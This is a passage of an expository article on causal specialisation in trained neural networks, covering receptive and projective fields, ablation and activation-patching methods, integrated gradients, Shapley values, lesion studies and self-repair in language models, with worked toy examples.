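# Causal specialisation in trained neural networks and its relation to representation

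## What a component responds to and what it affects

A part of a trained neural network is causally specialised when it contributes much more to some of the network's tasks or outputs than to others. Such parts develop during training without anyone planning them. Much of what researchers know about individual parts, though, comes from observing when they are active. A unit that responds to pictures of dogs is soon called a "dog unit". Calling it that conflates the causal claim that the unit helps the network to answer "dog", through its effects further along in the network, with the representational claim that the unit stands for dogs. It is hard to say whether evidence for either claim supports the other.

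### Networks and their components

An artificial neural network uses a series of layers to turn one list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, into another, such as a score for each possible label. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Each unit in a layer, or *neuron*, multiplies every number it receives by a *weight*, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function to produce its *activation* on that input. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(s) = max(0, s), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Many older networks used an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Without a nonlinear function, a stack of layers could compute only what a single layer of weighted sums can.

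The weights begin as small random numbers. In training, the network receives an example, and an algorithm compares its output with the desired one and works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error. Each weight then moves a little in the direction that reduces the error. This is *gradient descent*, and back-propagation is the standard way of computing how the error changes with each weight, working from the output layer back towards the input. Nobody assigns a job to a hidden unit. The philosopher Patricia Churchland and the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski stress this point in *Neural Representation and Neural Computation* (1990), where they discuss NETtalk, a network from the 1980s that learned to convert English spelling into speech sounds. They emphasise that NETtalk, which had 309 units and 18,629 weights, started with no built-in organisation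 for mapping letters to sounds.

A *component* is any part of a network that an experimenter can single out and change, such as a neuron. Convolutional networks, which were designed for images, apply the same small set of weights at each position in the image. This produces a map of activations called a *channel*, which researchers often treat as a single component. Transformers, the design behind large language models, process text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and contain *attention heads*. For each token, a head computes a weight for every earlier token and brings in information from them according to those weights. Some transformers also have *experts*, which are parallel sub-networks. A small routing layer switches on only a few of them for each token.

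A component can also span several neurons. If a layer has n neurons, its activations on a given input form a point in n-dimensional space, and any fixed weighting of the neurons defines a *direction* in that space. The direction's activation is how far the point lies along it. An experimenter can raise, lower or remove this activation, as with a single neuron, and can do the same to a chosen set of network weights.

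A component is *selective* when it responds more strongly to some inputs than to others. Measuring this requires only a set of inputs and a record of activations. In *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) studied the units of an image classifier the way an electrophysiologist studies nerve cells. They found many units that preferred a particular curvature in an object's outline, regardless of the outline's position in the image. These units were nearly as selective as exemplary cells in V4, a middle stage of the primate visual system. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) starts with a unit and finds the images that activate it most. It then identifies the regions of each image that produce the high activation and aligns them to see what they have in common.

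A *linear probe* tests whether a property of the input can be predicted from the activations of many neurons together. The experimenter records a layer's activations a₁, …, aₙ on many inputs, labels each input for the property (such as whether a sentence is in the past tense), and trains a separate classifier to predict the label from a weighted sum w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ + b. If the classifier does well on new inputs, the property is *decodable* from that layer. But because the classifier is not part of the network, its success doesn't show that the next layer combines the activations in the same way or uses the property at all.

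### Two units that respond alike

A network with one input x, two hidden units and one output y is enough to pull the two claims about the "dog unit" apart:

h₁ = ReLU(x)

h₂ = ReLU(x)

y = 2h₁ − h₂

Both hidden units have zero activation when x is negative, and both have an activation of 3 when x is 3. Any test of selectivity gives them the same score, and a probe that reads x from one unit works equally well on the other. At x = 3 the output is 6 − 3 = 3. Setting h₁ to zero, the simplest kind of ablation, lowers the output to −3, while setting h₂ to zero raises it to 6. So h₁ increases the output and h₂ decreases it, a difference that no record of their activations alone would show.

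Observing the network's input-output behaviour would not reveal the difference between h₁ and h₂ either. The output equals ReLU(x) for every x, and a network with y = h₁ and no second unit would compute the same function. The two units differ only in their outgoing connections.

The unit h₂ lowers y by x whenever x is positive, but people can disagree about what it represents. Someone who goes by what the unit responds to will say that it represents the size of x when x is positive, so h₁ and h₂ have the same content and opposite effects. Someone who goes by its effect might say that h₂ represents something like a reason to lower the output, in which case the two units differ in content. The arithmetic is the same on both readings, so choosing between them requires a theory of representation, and philosophy and cognitive science have several.

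During training, though, what a unit affects influences what it comes to respond to, because the correction reaches each hidden unit through its outgoing weight. One step of gradient descent on the toy network shows this. Suppose the target output at x = 3 is 4, but the network outputs 3. With half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.01, the outgoing weights move from 2 to 2.03 and from −1 to −0.97. The incoming weights both start at 1. The one into h₁ rises to 1.06 because increasing h₁ raises the output, and the one into h₂ falls to 0.97 because increasing h₂ lowers it. The new output is about 3.63. Both units still respond to exactly the same values of x, since a single input leaves little room for them to diverge, but with a hundred inputs they could diverge much further.

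### Receptive and projective fields

Neuroscience has names for both what a neuron responds to and what it affects. The first, its *receptive field*, is usually "the region of stimulus space that causes a neural firing response", in the words of the review *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018). Machine learning borrowed the term and partly changed its meaning. In the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a unit's receptive field consists of all the elements in earlier layers that may affect its value, which can be worked out from the network's wiring before training. The neuroscience sense also includes which patterns in that region excite the unit, and this is the sense that matters for questions about function. The 2018 review reports that, in this sense, early units in image classifiers have edge-like receptive fields, later units respond to more complex textures,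 and units in the final layer are specific to a class of object.

The *projective field* is the output-side counterpart of the receptive field, and it also has a narrow and a wide sense. Le and Borji (2017), in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*, define it as the set of neurons to which a neuron sends its output. By that definition h₁ and h₂ have the same projective field, y, so the definition misses what distinguishes them. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, use the wide sense, in which the projective field is the unit's effect on what is downstream, up to the output. A unit's contribution is then the composition of its receptive and projective fields, since the input changes the unit and the unit changes the output. The wide sense is more useful and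 closer to the term's original purpose.

### The shape-from-shading network

In 1962, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that single neurons in the visual cortex of cats respond better to oriented bars and edges than to spots of light. Most later researchers took this to mean that these neurons detect the boundaries of objects. *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing* (Sejnowski and Lehky, 1987) points out that boundaries are rare in images, yet most cells in visual cortex prefer bars and edges. The same cells also respond, less vigorously, to texture and to gradual changes of brightness. If those weaker responses carry useful information, what is it used for?

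One candidate was the shape of surfaces. At any point, a curved surface curves most in one direction and least in the direction at right angles to it. The curvatures in these two directions are called the principal curvatures. A cylinder, for example, curves around its girth but not along its length. Shading carries information about these curvatures, but it also depends on where the light comes from, so the problem is to recover the curvatures under any lighting.

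Sejnowski and Lehky trained a three-layer network to do this on 2,000 images of matte parabolic surfaces. The images varied in the direction of the light, the size of the two curvatures, the direction of the larger one, and the position of the surface's centre. They contained no sharp boundaries, so shading was the only cue. A bump lit from above looks like a hollow lit from below, so to avoid this ambiguity, the light always came from above and both curvatures of a surface had the same sign.

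The 122 input units formed two overlapping hexagonal arrays of 61, modelled on cells in the retina and the relay station behind it. Each "ON" unit responded to a spot brighter than its surroundings, and each "OFF" unit to a darker one. The 24 output units formed a grid of four rows and six columns, and the experimenters fixed the meaning of each in advance. The columns represented the orientation of the surface. Each unit had a preferred orientation and responded less the further the true orientation was from it. A single unit's activation was therefore ambiguous, but the pattern along a row determined the orientation, much as three types of broadly tuned receptor in the eye are enough to distinguish many colours. The top two rows represented the smaller curvature and the bottom two the larger, with one row of each pair for convex surfaces and the other for concave ones. Curvature was coded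 more crudely than orientation, because the preferred values in neighbouring rows were too far apart for the units' responses to overlap.

The network had 27 hidden units between the two layers, and the experimenters did not specify what any of them should do. After about 40,000 presentations, the outputs had an average correlation of 0.9 with the correct values, and the network also gave good answers for images outside the training set.

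Most of the hidden units had developed oriented receptive fields, with excitatory and inhibitory zones like those of the cells Hubel and Wiesel described. Anyone who recorded from them while showing bars of light would have called them edge or bar detectors, yet none of the network's inputs had contained edges. Oriented fields are also useful for inferring shape from shading, and *Characterizing Ambiguity in Light Source Invariant Shape from Shading* (2013) gives one reason. On a smooth gradient, orientation-tuned cells respond most strongly along the line of constant brightness, and the pattern of those lines constrains the shape of the surface.

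These similar-looking hidden units fell into three groups according to their outgoing weights. In the first group, the weights differed sharply between columns of the output grid but hardly at all between rows, and the units supplied information about the direction of greatest curvature. The second group had the reverse pattern and supplied information about whether the surface was convex or concave. One of its units, for example, strongly inhibited the output units for positive curvature, with little difference between orientations. Few units supplied both kinds of information. A small third group distinguished the larger curvature from the smaller and seemed to carry information about the ratio between them. Sejnowski and Lehky retrained the network many times from different random weights, and the same three types appeared each time, though the details of the receptive fields varied. About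 20 hidden units were enough for full performance. Extra units developed no pattern of connections, and removing them made no difference.

The projective fields of the hidden units showed that they were causally specialised. *Network model of shape-from-shading* (Lehky and Sejnowski, 1988, *Nature*) concluded more generally that it is difficult to deduce what a neuron does from its receptive field alone, and that its connections to later stages also matter.

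The output units get less attention but illustrate the point even more clearly, because the experimenters had defined their function, which was to signal curvature and its orientation. When Sejnowski and Lehky tested them with bars of light, these units were also tuned to orientation, and they responded less when the bar was too long. Some cells with complex receptive fields in visual cortex behave the same way. A physiologist who found such a unit in an animal would be unlikely to guess from these responses that it signalled curvature.

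The model shows that cells in visual cortex could compute shape from shading, but it does not show that they do. It also shows that edge detection is not the only function compatible with their responses. *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* trained a network to encode patches of natural images using few active units at a time. This network had no curvatures to report, yet it too developed edge-like and bar-like receptive fields, in the same variety of shapes as those of cells in macaque visual cortex. Similar receptive fields can therefore develop in networks with quite different functions, and someone who sees only the fields cannot tell which function produced them.

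A unit's receptive field still narrows down its possible roles, even though it does not determine which one the unit has. In the shading network, the few units that compared the larger curvature with the smaller had circular receptive fields, while the units around them had oriented ones, so a circular field was a good clue to a distinctive role. More generally, a unit can pass on only what its activation varies with, so one that responds identically to every orientation cannot by itself inform the output layer about orientation.

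How far a component's responses narrow down its possible effects is an empirical question, and in real brains the two are sometimes related. Matsui and Ohki (2013), in *Target dependence of orientation and direction selectivity of corticocortical projection neurons*, studied neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice that send their output to other visual areas. They found that the neurons' selectivity depended on which area they projected to, and they suggest that this routing contributes to the specialisation of the receiving areas. If this holds generally, a neuron's responses would be at least a statistical guide to where its output goes, but they would not show what effect the output has there.

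### When the weights are not enough

Projective fields are hard to measure in an animal. In 2006 Sejnowski contributed the question of what they are to a collection of 23 open problems in neuroscience. Choe's lecture slides *What are the Projective Fields of Cortical Neurons?* (2007) summarise the complaint that experimenters can measure what a neuron responds to, but that this leaves out how it affects other neurons. In an artificial network, researchers can inspect every weight. *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes* (2026) does for a small classifier of handwritten digits roughly what Sejnowski and Lehky did for shading. It shows what a hidden neuron responds to by averaging the images that go with a given pattern of activation. Beside this average it shows a map of the neuron's weights to the ten output units, where a positive weight counts in favour of a digit and a negative weight against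 it.

Both networks are unusually easy to interpret because their hidden units connect directly to outputs whose meaning the designers had fixed. Sejnowski and Lehky explicitly relied on this when they inferred each unit's function. The layout of the output grid probably also influenced the three groups they found. If the output units had coded curvature in some other way, the hidden units might have fallen into different groups based on their outgoing weights. Sejnowski and Lehky also warned that some hidden units might jointly supply information that inspecting single units would not reveal.

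A unit in an early layer of a deep network sends its output to other hidden units, which nobody has labelled, and its influence passes through further nonlinearities before reaching the output. We can add one more unit to the toy network, z = ReLU(y − 5), and treat z as the output. When x is 3, y is 3 and z is 0, and removing h₁ does not change z. When x is 8, y is 8 and z is 3, and removing h₁ reduces z to 0. The weights are the same in both cases, but the effect of h₁ on z depends on the input because the last unit is off in the first case and on in the second.

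For this reason Melander and colleagues compute contributions separately for each input and distinguish the sign of a unit's contribution (its net effect on the output) from the sign of any particular weight. They point out that a hidden unit in the image classifier ResNet-50, which has many layers, can be highly active and still reduce the score of the answer under study, as h₂ does.

Even in a language model, some connections between components can be identified from the weights alone. *Circuit Insights* (2025) examines "features", components that an auxiliary network extracts from the model's activity. One feature, in layer 20, responds to variants of the word "all". Two of its strongest incoming connections, from features in layers 16 and 18, stand out in the weights alone, and both appear again when the model processes the prompt "The team completed all". Other connections active on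 that prompt depend on the preceding words, so finding them requires running the model.

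## Measuring a component's causal contribution

An experimenter who can run a network can also interfere with it. The basic experiment is to run the network twice on the same input, once normally and once with a component's activation changed, and to compare the outputs. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, write the effect of the change as

m(x | h = h(x)) − m(x | do(h = h′))

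Here x is the input, h(x) is the component's normal activation, and h′ is the value the experimenter puts in its place. The "do" marks a value imposed from outside the network. The experimenter must choose m, a score computed from the network's output.

A component's causal contribution is measured relative to a score and a set of inputs, and the same component can have a large effect on one score and none on another. In the toy network, where y = 2h₁ − h₂ and z = ReLU(y − 5), removing h₁ at x = 3 lowers y by 6 but leaves z unchanged. For an image classifier, the score might be accuracy or the margin by which the correct label beats its closest rival. An ablation that halves every margin leaves accuracy unchanged. Studies of language models often use the difference between the model's scores for two possible next words.

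### What to put in a component's place

An experimenter can't simply remove a component, because later layers still compute with whatever value they receive in its place. *Zero ablation* replaces the component's activation with 0. This is a natural way to switch off a ReLU unit whose activation is already 0 on most inputs. But if a unit's activation always lies between 9 and 11, and the next layer subtracts 10 from it, the result normally lies between −1 and 1. Zero ablation makes that result −10 on every input, so the network may fail badly even if it never used the variation in the unit's activation.

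*Mean ablation* replaces a component's activation with its average over many inputs. This treats the average as neutral, which is wrong for a unit that is 0 on half the inputs and 10 on the other half, because its activation is never the average, 5. *Resampling ablation* replaces the activation with the component's activation on another, randomly chosen input. The component does take this value in practice, but the value may conflict with the information other components carry about the current input. The results also depend on which input is chosen, so experimenters average over several random choices.

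Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which all these replacements do harm. "Deletion" is the loss of information that the component carried about the input. "Spoofing" is the effect of the inserted value itself, which can make the network treat the input as a different one or put later layers into a state that never arose in training. Only deletion bears on what the component was contributing. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson look for the constant that does the least damage:

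a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x; h = a), M(x))

M(x) is the intact network's output, M(x; h = a) is its output with the component h fixed at a, and the loss L measures how far apart they are. No replacement that ignores the input can have a lower average loss than the best constant a, because a random replacement's average loss is a weighted average of the losses of the constants it draws from.

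They compared the methods on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, using indirect object identification, a task in which the model should complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". For the median component, the loss under *optimal ablation* was 33% of the loss under mean ablation, 18% of the loss under resampling and 11% of the loss under zero ablation. Most of the damage measured by the older methods was therefore spoofing. Optimal ablation is also biased, because if a network depends on a component only for a steady value, like the 10 above, the best constant supplies that value and the measured contribution is close to zero.

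### Patching in two directions

*Activation patching* takes the replacement activation from a run on a second input, which differs from the first in the respect under study. For the Mary and John sentence, this "corrupted" input might have three different names, so that none repeats. One version, *noising*, runs the network on the clean input and inserts a component's activation from the corrupted one, to see how much this damages the answer. The other, *denoising*, runs the network on the corrupted input and inserts the clean activation, to see how much this restores the answer. Researchers also use the same operation, called an "interchange intervention", to test what a component represents.

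Noising and denoising can give opposite results. Suppose a task needs both components A and B. Damaging either one in a clean run (noising) makes the task fail, but restoring only one in a corrupted run (denoising) has no effect because the other is still missing. If either component is enough on its own, damaging one has no effect, while restoring one makes the task succeed. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that noising finds all the components of an AND but can miss components of an OR, and that denoising does the reverse. Both methods find components whose effects add up.

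Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, work out exactly how far apart the two estimates are. Let Y(r, c) be the score when the network runs on input r while the component has its activation from input c, with 1 for clean and 0 for corrupted. Noising measures Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) and denoising measures Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0). The difference between them is

Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0)

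This is an interaction term: it measures how much the component's effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing.

In GPT-2 small, the interaction is sometimes nearly as large as the effect. Attention heads known as name movers copy the correct name to the output. One of them scored 2.58 under denoising, the highest of all 144 heads, but only 0.29 under noising, which put it twelfth. Nine heads that help the model detect the repeated name all ranked in the top 26 under noising but scored close to zero under denoising, because restoring them does little when the rest of the network is processing a prompt with no repeated name.

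The interaction shrinks when the two inputs are very similar, and it vanishes if everything after the component is linear. When the inputs differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the rank correlation between noising and denoising scores was 0.996 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation). It was 0.51 for the names task with three new names, and 0.10 for a year-comparison task in the larger GPT-2 XL.

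### Gradients

Patching requires a separate run of the network for each component, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, and a large model has many components. Back-propagation needs much less computation, since a single backward pass gives the derivative of the score F with respect to every activation. Multiplying this derivative by the planned change, (h − h′) × ∂F/∂h, estimates the effect of patching. The estimate is exact if F is linear between h′ and h.

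Otherwise, the estimate can be far off. In the toy network at x = 8, both hidden units have an activation of 8, y is 8 and z is 3. The derivatives of z are 2 for h₁ and −1 for h₂, so with zero as the replacement the estimates are 16 and −8. The first estimate is more than five times the entire output, but removing h₁ lowers z by only 3, because the final ReLU's output cannot go below zero.

*Integrated gradients* addresses this by averaging the derivative along a path. Let h be the list of a layer's activations on the input and h′ a baseline list, such as all zeros. The score for unit i is

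IGᵢ = (hᵢ − hᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂hᵢ (h′ + α(h − h′)) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the whole layer moves in a straight line from the baseline to its actual state, and the integral averages unit i's derivative along that path. In the toy network, y is 8α along the path, so the final unit is off until α reaches 0.625 and on for the remaining 0.375. The scores are 8 × 2 × 0.375 = 6 for h₁ and 8 × (−1) × 0.375 = −3 for h₂. They add up to 3, which is the change in z from the baseline to the actual state. Integrated gradients scores always add up to the change in the output. In large models, researchers approximate the integral with a few points. The version in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* moves the input from corrupted to clean and averages each component's gradient along that path.

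Integrated gradients can miss a unit's causal effect because its path covers only some of the network's possible states. At x = 3, y never rises above 3 along the path from the baseline, so the final unit stays off and both scores are zero. Yet removing h₂ alone raises y to 6 and z to 1. The path scales both units together, so it never includes a state in which only h₂ is absent.

### Shapley values

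Another approach is to measure a component's effect in every possible context. Lloyd Shapley introduced the *Shapley value* in the 1950s as a fair way of dividing what a group of players earns together. In a network the players are components, and v(S) is the score when only the components in the set S are intact. Start with none of them, restore them one at a time in some order, and note how much the score rises or falls when each one returns. A component's Shapley value is the average of its change over all n! orders:

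φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ_R [v(Sᵢ(R) ∪ {i}) − v(Sᵢ(R))]

where R is an order and Sᵢ(R) is the set of components that come before i in it.

In any single order, the changes take the score from v(∅), with nothing intact, to v(N), with everything intact, so they sum to v(N) − v(∅). The components' average changes across orders have the same sum, a property called *efficiency*. If the score is zero with nothing intact, the contributions add up to the network's whole score. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) lists three further properties: components that contribute equally to every set get equal values, a component that never changes the score gets zero, and when two scores are added, each component's value is the sum of its values for the two scores. The Shapley value is the only measure with all four properties.

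Consider a task that succeeds (value 1) only if unit C and at least one of A and B are intact. If we ablate one unit at a time, losing A does no harm because B is still there, losing B does no harm because A is, and losing C makes the task fail. The single-ablation effects are A = 0, B = 0 and C = 1. For the Shapley values, there are six orders in which to restore the units:

| Order of restoration | Added by A | Added by B | Added by C |
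|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | **1/6** | **1/6** | **2/3** |

Unit A makes a difference only if C is already in place and B is not, which happens in one of the six orders. The values sum to 1, as efficiency requires. The single-ablation effects also sum to 1 here, but they don't have to. They would sum to 2 for a task that needs both of two units, and to 0 for a task that either unit can do alone.

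Single ablation measures whether the task survives the loss of one unit from an otherwise intact network. It suits pruning a single unit, since either A or B can be removed safely, but removing both because each scored zero would destroy the task. Restoring one unit to a fully damaged network tests whether that unit is enough by itself, and none of the three is, so they all score 0. Chen and colleagues' rule that denoising finds the parts of an OR assumes that the OR connects directly to the output, whereas this one feeds into an AND. The Shapley value is the amount a unit adds on average when units are restored in random order. It is suitable for dividing up credit, but it doesn't show why A gets 1/6. If A, B and C had independently added 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 to the score, their Shapley values would have been the same.

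### Lesions in a game-playing network

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared single and multiple lesions in a network small enough to examine completely. It had 19 neurons and 51 connections and played the arcade game Space Invaders. A separate network compressed each frame of the game to six numbers, and the player received two frames at a time through its 12 input neurons. Its six output neurons represented the available actions. Fakhar and Hilgetag used an evolutionary algorithm to set both the wiring and the weights, so that they would not have to design the wiring themselves. The network scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human.

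They first lesioned every neuron and every connection one at a time, with 512 trials of 16 games for each lesion. Only two neurons, both inputs, turned out to be important. The most damaging connection to remove was a loop from neuron 0 to itself. This was puzzling, because cutting all 11 of neuron 0's connections at once, including the loop, had almost no effect.

They then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders, which involved around 70,000 different combinations of lesions. Neuron 0, which had seemed irrelevant, now ranked first. Input neuron −4 and its connection to neuron 0 both received large negative values, which means that on average the network did better without them. Cutting this connection alone had made no difference.

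The wiring explains these results. Neuron 0 is the output for "no action". Input −4 excites it, and the loop inhibits it. With the loop gone, neuron 0 becomes more active than the other outputs, so the player stops moving and gets shot. If the connection from −4 is cut as well, nothing drives neuron 0 and the player recovers. The network had kept a harmful connection as it evolved and gained a loop that cancels it. A similar recovery after a second lesion in cats is known as the Sprague effect.

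To find such pairs, Fakhar and Hilgetag treat two elements as one, calculate the pair's Shapley value, and subtract each element's value when the other is lesioned. In the example with A, B and C, this gives −1/2 for A and B, which are redundant, and +1/2 for A and C, which work together. In the game-playing network, the loop and the connection from −4 had by far the largest positive interaction.

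Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single lesions gave biased results, which is true if the aim is to divide credit among components. But the single lesion of neuron 0 correctly showed that the intact network does not need it. The neuron ranks high only because of cases in which other parts were already missing. Single lesions were most misleading about the loop. Anyone who saw only the result of lesioning it would think it was essential for playing, when its role was to suppress an input that the network could have done without.

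The single lesions that most reduced the score also caused the largest changes in the correlations between neurons' activity. This second measurement would not have exposed the mistake, because it seemed to confirm that the lesioned components were important. The Shapley values showed no relationship to these changes.

### Self-repair

Units A and B are redundant in a simple way, because each does its job whether or not the other is there. In language models, later layers can also change what they do after an earlier one is damaged. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model and 1,209 factual prompts. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. Its *direct effect* is what its output adds to the score of the model's preferred next word, with everything else unchanged. Its *total effect* is the change in that score when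 they ablate the layer and let all the later layers recalculate. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although we would expect it to be larger, since an ablation can also disrupt the later layers.

In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the correct word. Some late layers that normally lower the preferred word's score also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. An earlier suggestion was that models learn to compensate in this way from dropout, a training technique that switches off random units. This model was trained without dropout, and the cause remains unclear.

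Single attention heads show the same effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that later layers in several models partly make up for the loss of many individual heads. Some compensation occurred even for heads in the last layer, which have no attention or feed-forward layers after them. In the names task, according to *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the intact GPT-2 small prefers the correct name by a margin of 2.57. Removing the three main name-mover heads lowers this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads increase their combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

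Not every head labelled "backup" behaves like this. Vaidyanathan and colleagues looked at the four backup heads that most resemble name movers and found that three had about the same effect whether or not the main name movers were working. Another backup head's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were gone. One head that normally works against the correct name began to support it, so the sign of a contribution can also depend on which other components are intact.

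### Activations unlike any seen in training

Self-repair makes a component look less important than it is. Unnatural activations often make it look more important, because the network wasn't trained on them. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention, including patching, often push activations outside their natural range. This can be harmless if later layers respond to the new state as they would to a familiar one. But if the new state triggers a process that the network doesn't normally use, the experiment measures the wrong mechanism. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), one group showed that patching can produce the expected output through a normally dormant pathway, and another disputed that this is common in practice.

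In the names task, ablating the circuit overstates its contribution. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the activations of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small with those from a corrupted prompt, which lowered the margin by 3.68. Replacing only the 26 heads that researchers had identified as the circuit for this task lowered it by 4.75. The other 118 heads help when the circuit is working but push the output towards the wrong name when it isn't. Some of the damage from ablating the circuit therefore comes from how heads outside it respond to the ablation.

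### Remedies and their costs

An experimenter can keep activations natural by taking them from a closely matched input. Li and Janson think this was the best of the earlier methods. Of the methods they tested, optimal ablation ranked components most similarly to it (a rank correlation of 0.91, against 0.59 for zero ablation). But somebody has to design the matched inputs for each task, and some tasks may have no suitable ones. Optimal ablation doesn't need matched inputs, but it requires fitting a constant for every component and task. A more elaborate method is to train a second network on normal activations and use it to move altered ones back into the natural range.

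When a network has redundancy or self-repair, researchers need to remove several components at once. To find backup heads, Gong and colleagues measure each head's ablation effect with the main heads present and again with them removed, then look for heads whose effect has grown. This method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. It needs just two extra runs per head, but the researcher must already know which main heads to remove. When other sets of three heads, matched for the damage they cause, were removed instead, the figure fell to 40%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

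Shapley values require no such prior knowledge, but n components have 2ⁿ possible combinations, so researchers have to sample them. Dixit and colleagues estimated values for the 256 experts of Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 56 billion parameters, from 1,000 random orderings of the experts. This took almost nine days on one graphics processor. Attention heads and neurons are much smaller than experts, and there are far more of them.

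Shah and colleagues offer a compromise that takes less computation. They ablate a random 5 or 10% of an image classifier's components, record the margin for a given image, and repeat this many times with different random sets. They then use linear regression to estimate how much each component adds to the margin. Like the Shapley value, this estimate averages over many contexts, but most of the network always stays intact. The method still needed 50,000 random ablations for a network with 2,306 components and 200,000 for one with 82,944. In *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2026) infer contributions from a probability distribution over units.

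### How far the methods agree

The methods give the same results when the score is a weighted sum of the activations. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses this to check its calculations, since integrated gradients and a popular method based on Shapley values must give identical results for a linear classifier. Differences between their results come from nonlinearity, and how much they matter depends on the network and the task.

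Different methods often agree on a component whose effect is clearly larger than the others'. *Beyond Importance* (2026) tested factual recall in GPT-2 small and found that zero ablation, mean ablation and swapping activations between prompts all ranked the same early layer first, though the effect sizes differed. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) found that one attention layer, already identified by integrated gradients, ranked highest under both noising and denoising.

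Agreement is much weaker across full rankings. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained small transformers to reverse or sort lists of numbers and compared the size of each component's weight gradients with the effect of ablating it. The rank correlation was 0.72 for reversing but only 0.27 for sorting, and it was negative in one of the sorting networks. Redundancy seems to be part of the reason. Ablating the high-gradient components in the sorting networks one at a time reduced accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while ablating them together reduced it by 43.8. Ye describes this as 14 times what the individual results predict, but that overstates the gap because it compares the joint loss with the average loss from ablating one component rather than with the sum of the separate losses.

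Shah and colleagues ran a more demanding test, in which the scores had to predict the effects of new combinations of ablations. Across three image classifiers, predictions from their regression had correlations of 0.65 to 0.76 with the true results. The correlations were 0.34 to 0.65 for scores from ablating one component at a time, and only 0.00 to 0.11 for two methods based on integrated gradients. The regression had an advantage in this test because it had learned from ablations of the same kind and size. When they ablated twice as many components of one classifier, ResNet-50, the regression's correlation fell from 0.65 to 0.48. Scores from single ablations had lower correlations than the regression at both sizes.

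Some of the disagreement between methods arises because they measure different things, not because of error. *reward-lens* (2026) examined two models that score the answers of other language models, and compared each component's direct contribution to the final score with the effect of patching it. The rank correlation between the two measures averaged −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other. In one of the models, the last layers had the largest direct contributions, while patching had its largest effects in the first layers. Patching an early layer also changes what later layers compute, and direct contribution leaves that effect out, so neither ranking can replace the other.

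## Importance, specialisation and double dissociation

A ranking of components on one score measures their *importance*, the overall size of what they contribute. *Causal specialisation* takes at least two scores, because it concerns how much more a component contributes to some tasks than to others. Suppose a network performs tasks A and B, and an experimenter ablates four of its components one at a time:

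| Component | Accuracy lost on A (a) | Accuracy lost on B (b) | Total (a + b) | Index (a − b)/(a + b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0 |
| V | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.875 |
| W | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.32 | −0.875 |
| Z | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1 |

The index is 1 when performance drops only on task A, −1 when it drops only on task B, and 0 when it drops equally on both. U is the most important component but isn't specialised at all. Z has a perfect specialisation score but hardly affects the network's performance.

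Z's score is also fragile. If each task has 100 test items, Z's effect is only one extra mistake, and if that mistake had been on task B, the index would have been −1. Moving one of V's mistakes from A to B only lowers its index from 0.875 to 0.81. An index of specialisation should therefore be reported with the size of the effect and error bars.

The index also depends on the units used for the losses. If the intact network scores 100% on A, where guessing would score 10%, and 90% on B, where guessing would score 50%, then U's loss of 0.40 on each task is 44% of what the network could lose on A and all of what it could lose on B. Rescaling the losses this way changes U's index from 0 to −0.38. Both scales are legitimate, because raw losses measure extra mistakes and rescaled losses measure how much of each ability has gone. The index is not useful when an ablation improves performance on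 one of the tasks. With a = 0.10 and b = −0.08, for example, it is 9, so in such cases it is better to report the two losses themselves.

### Hubs in digit-classifying networks

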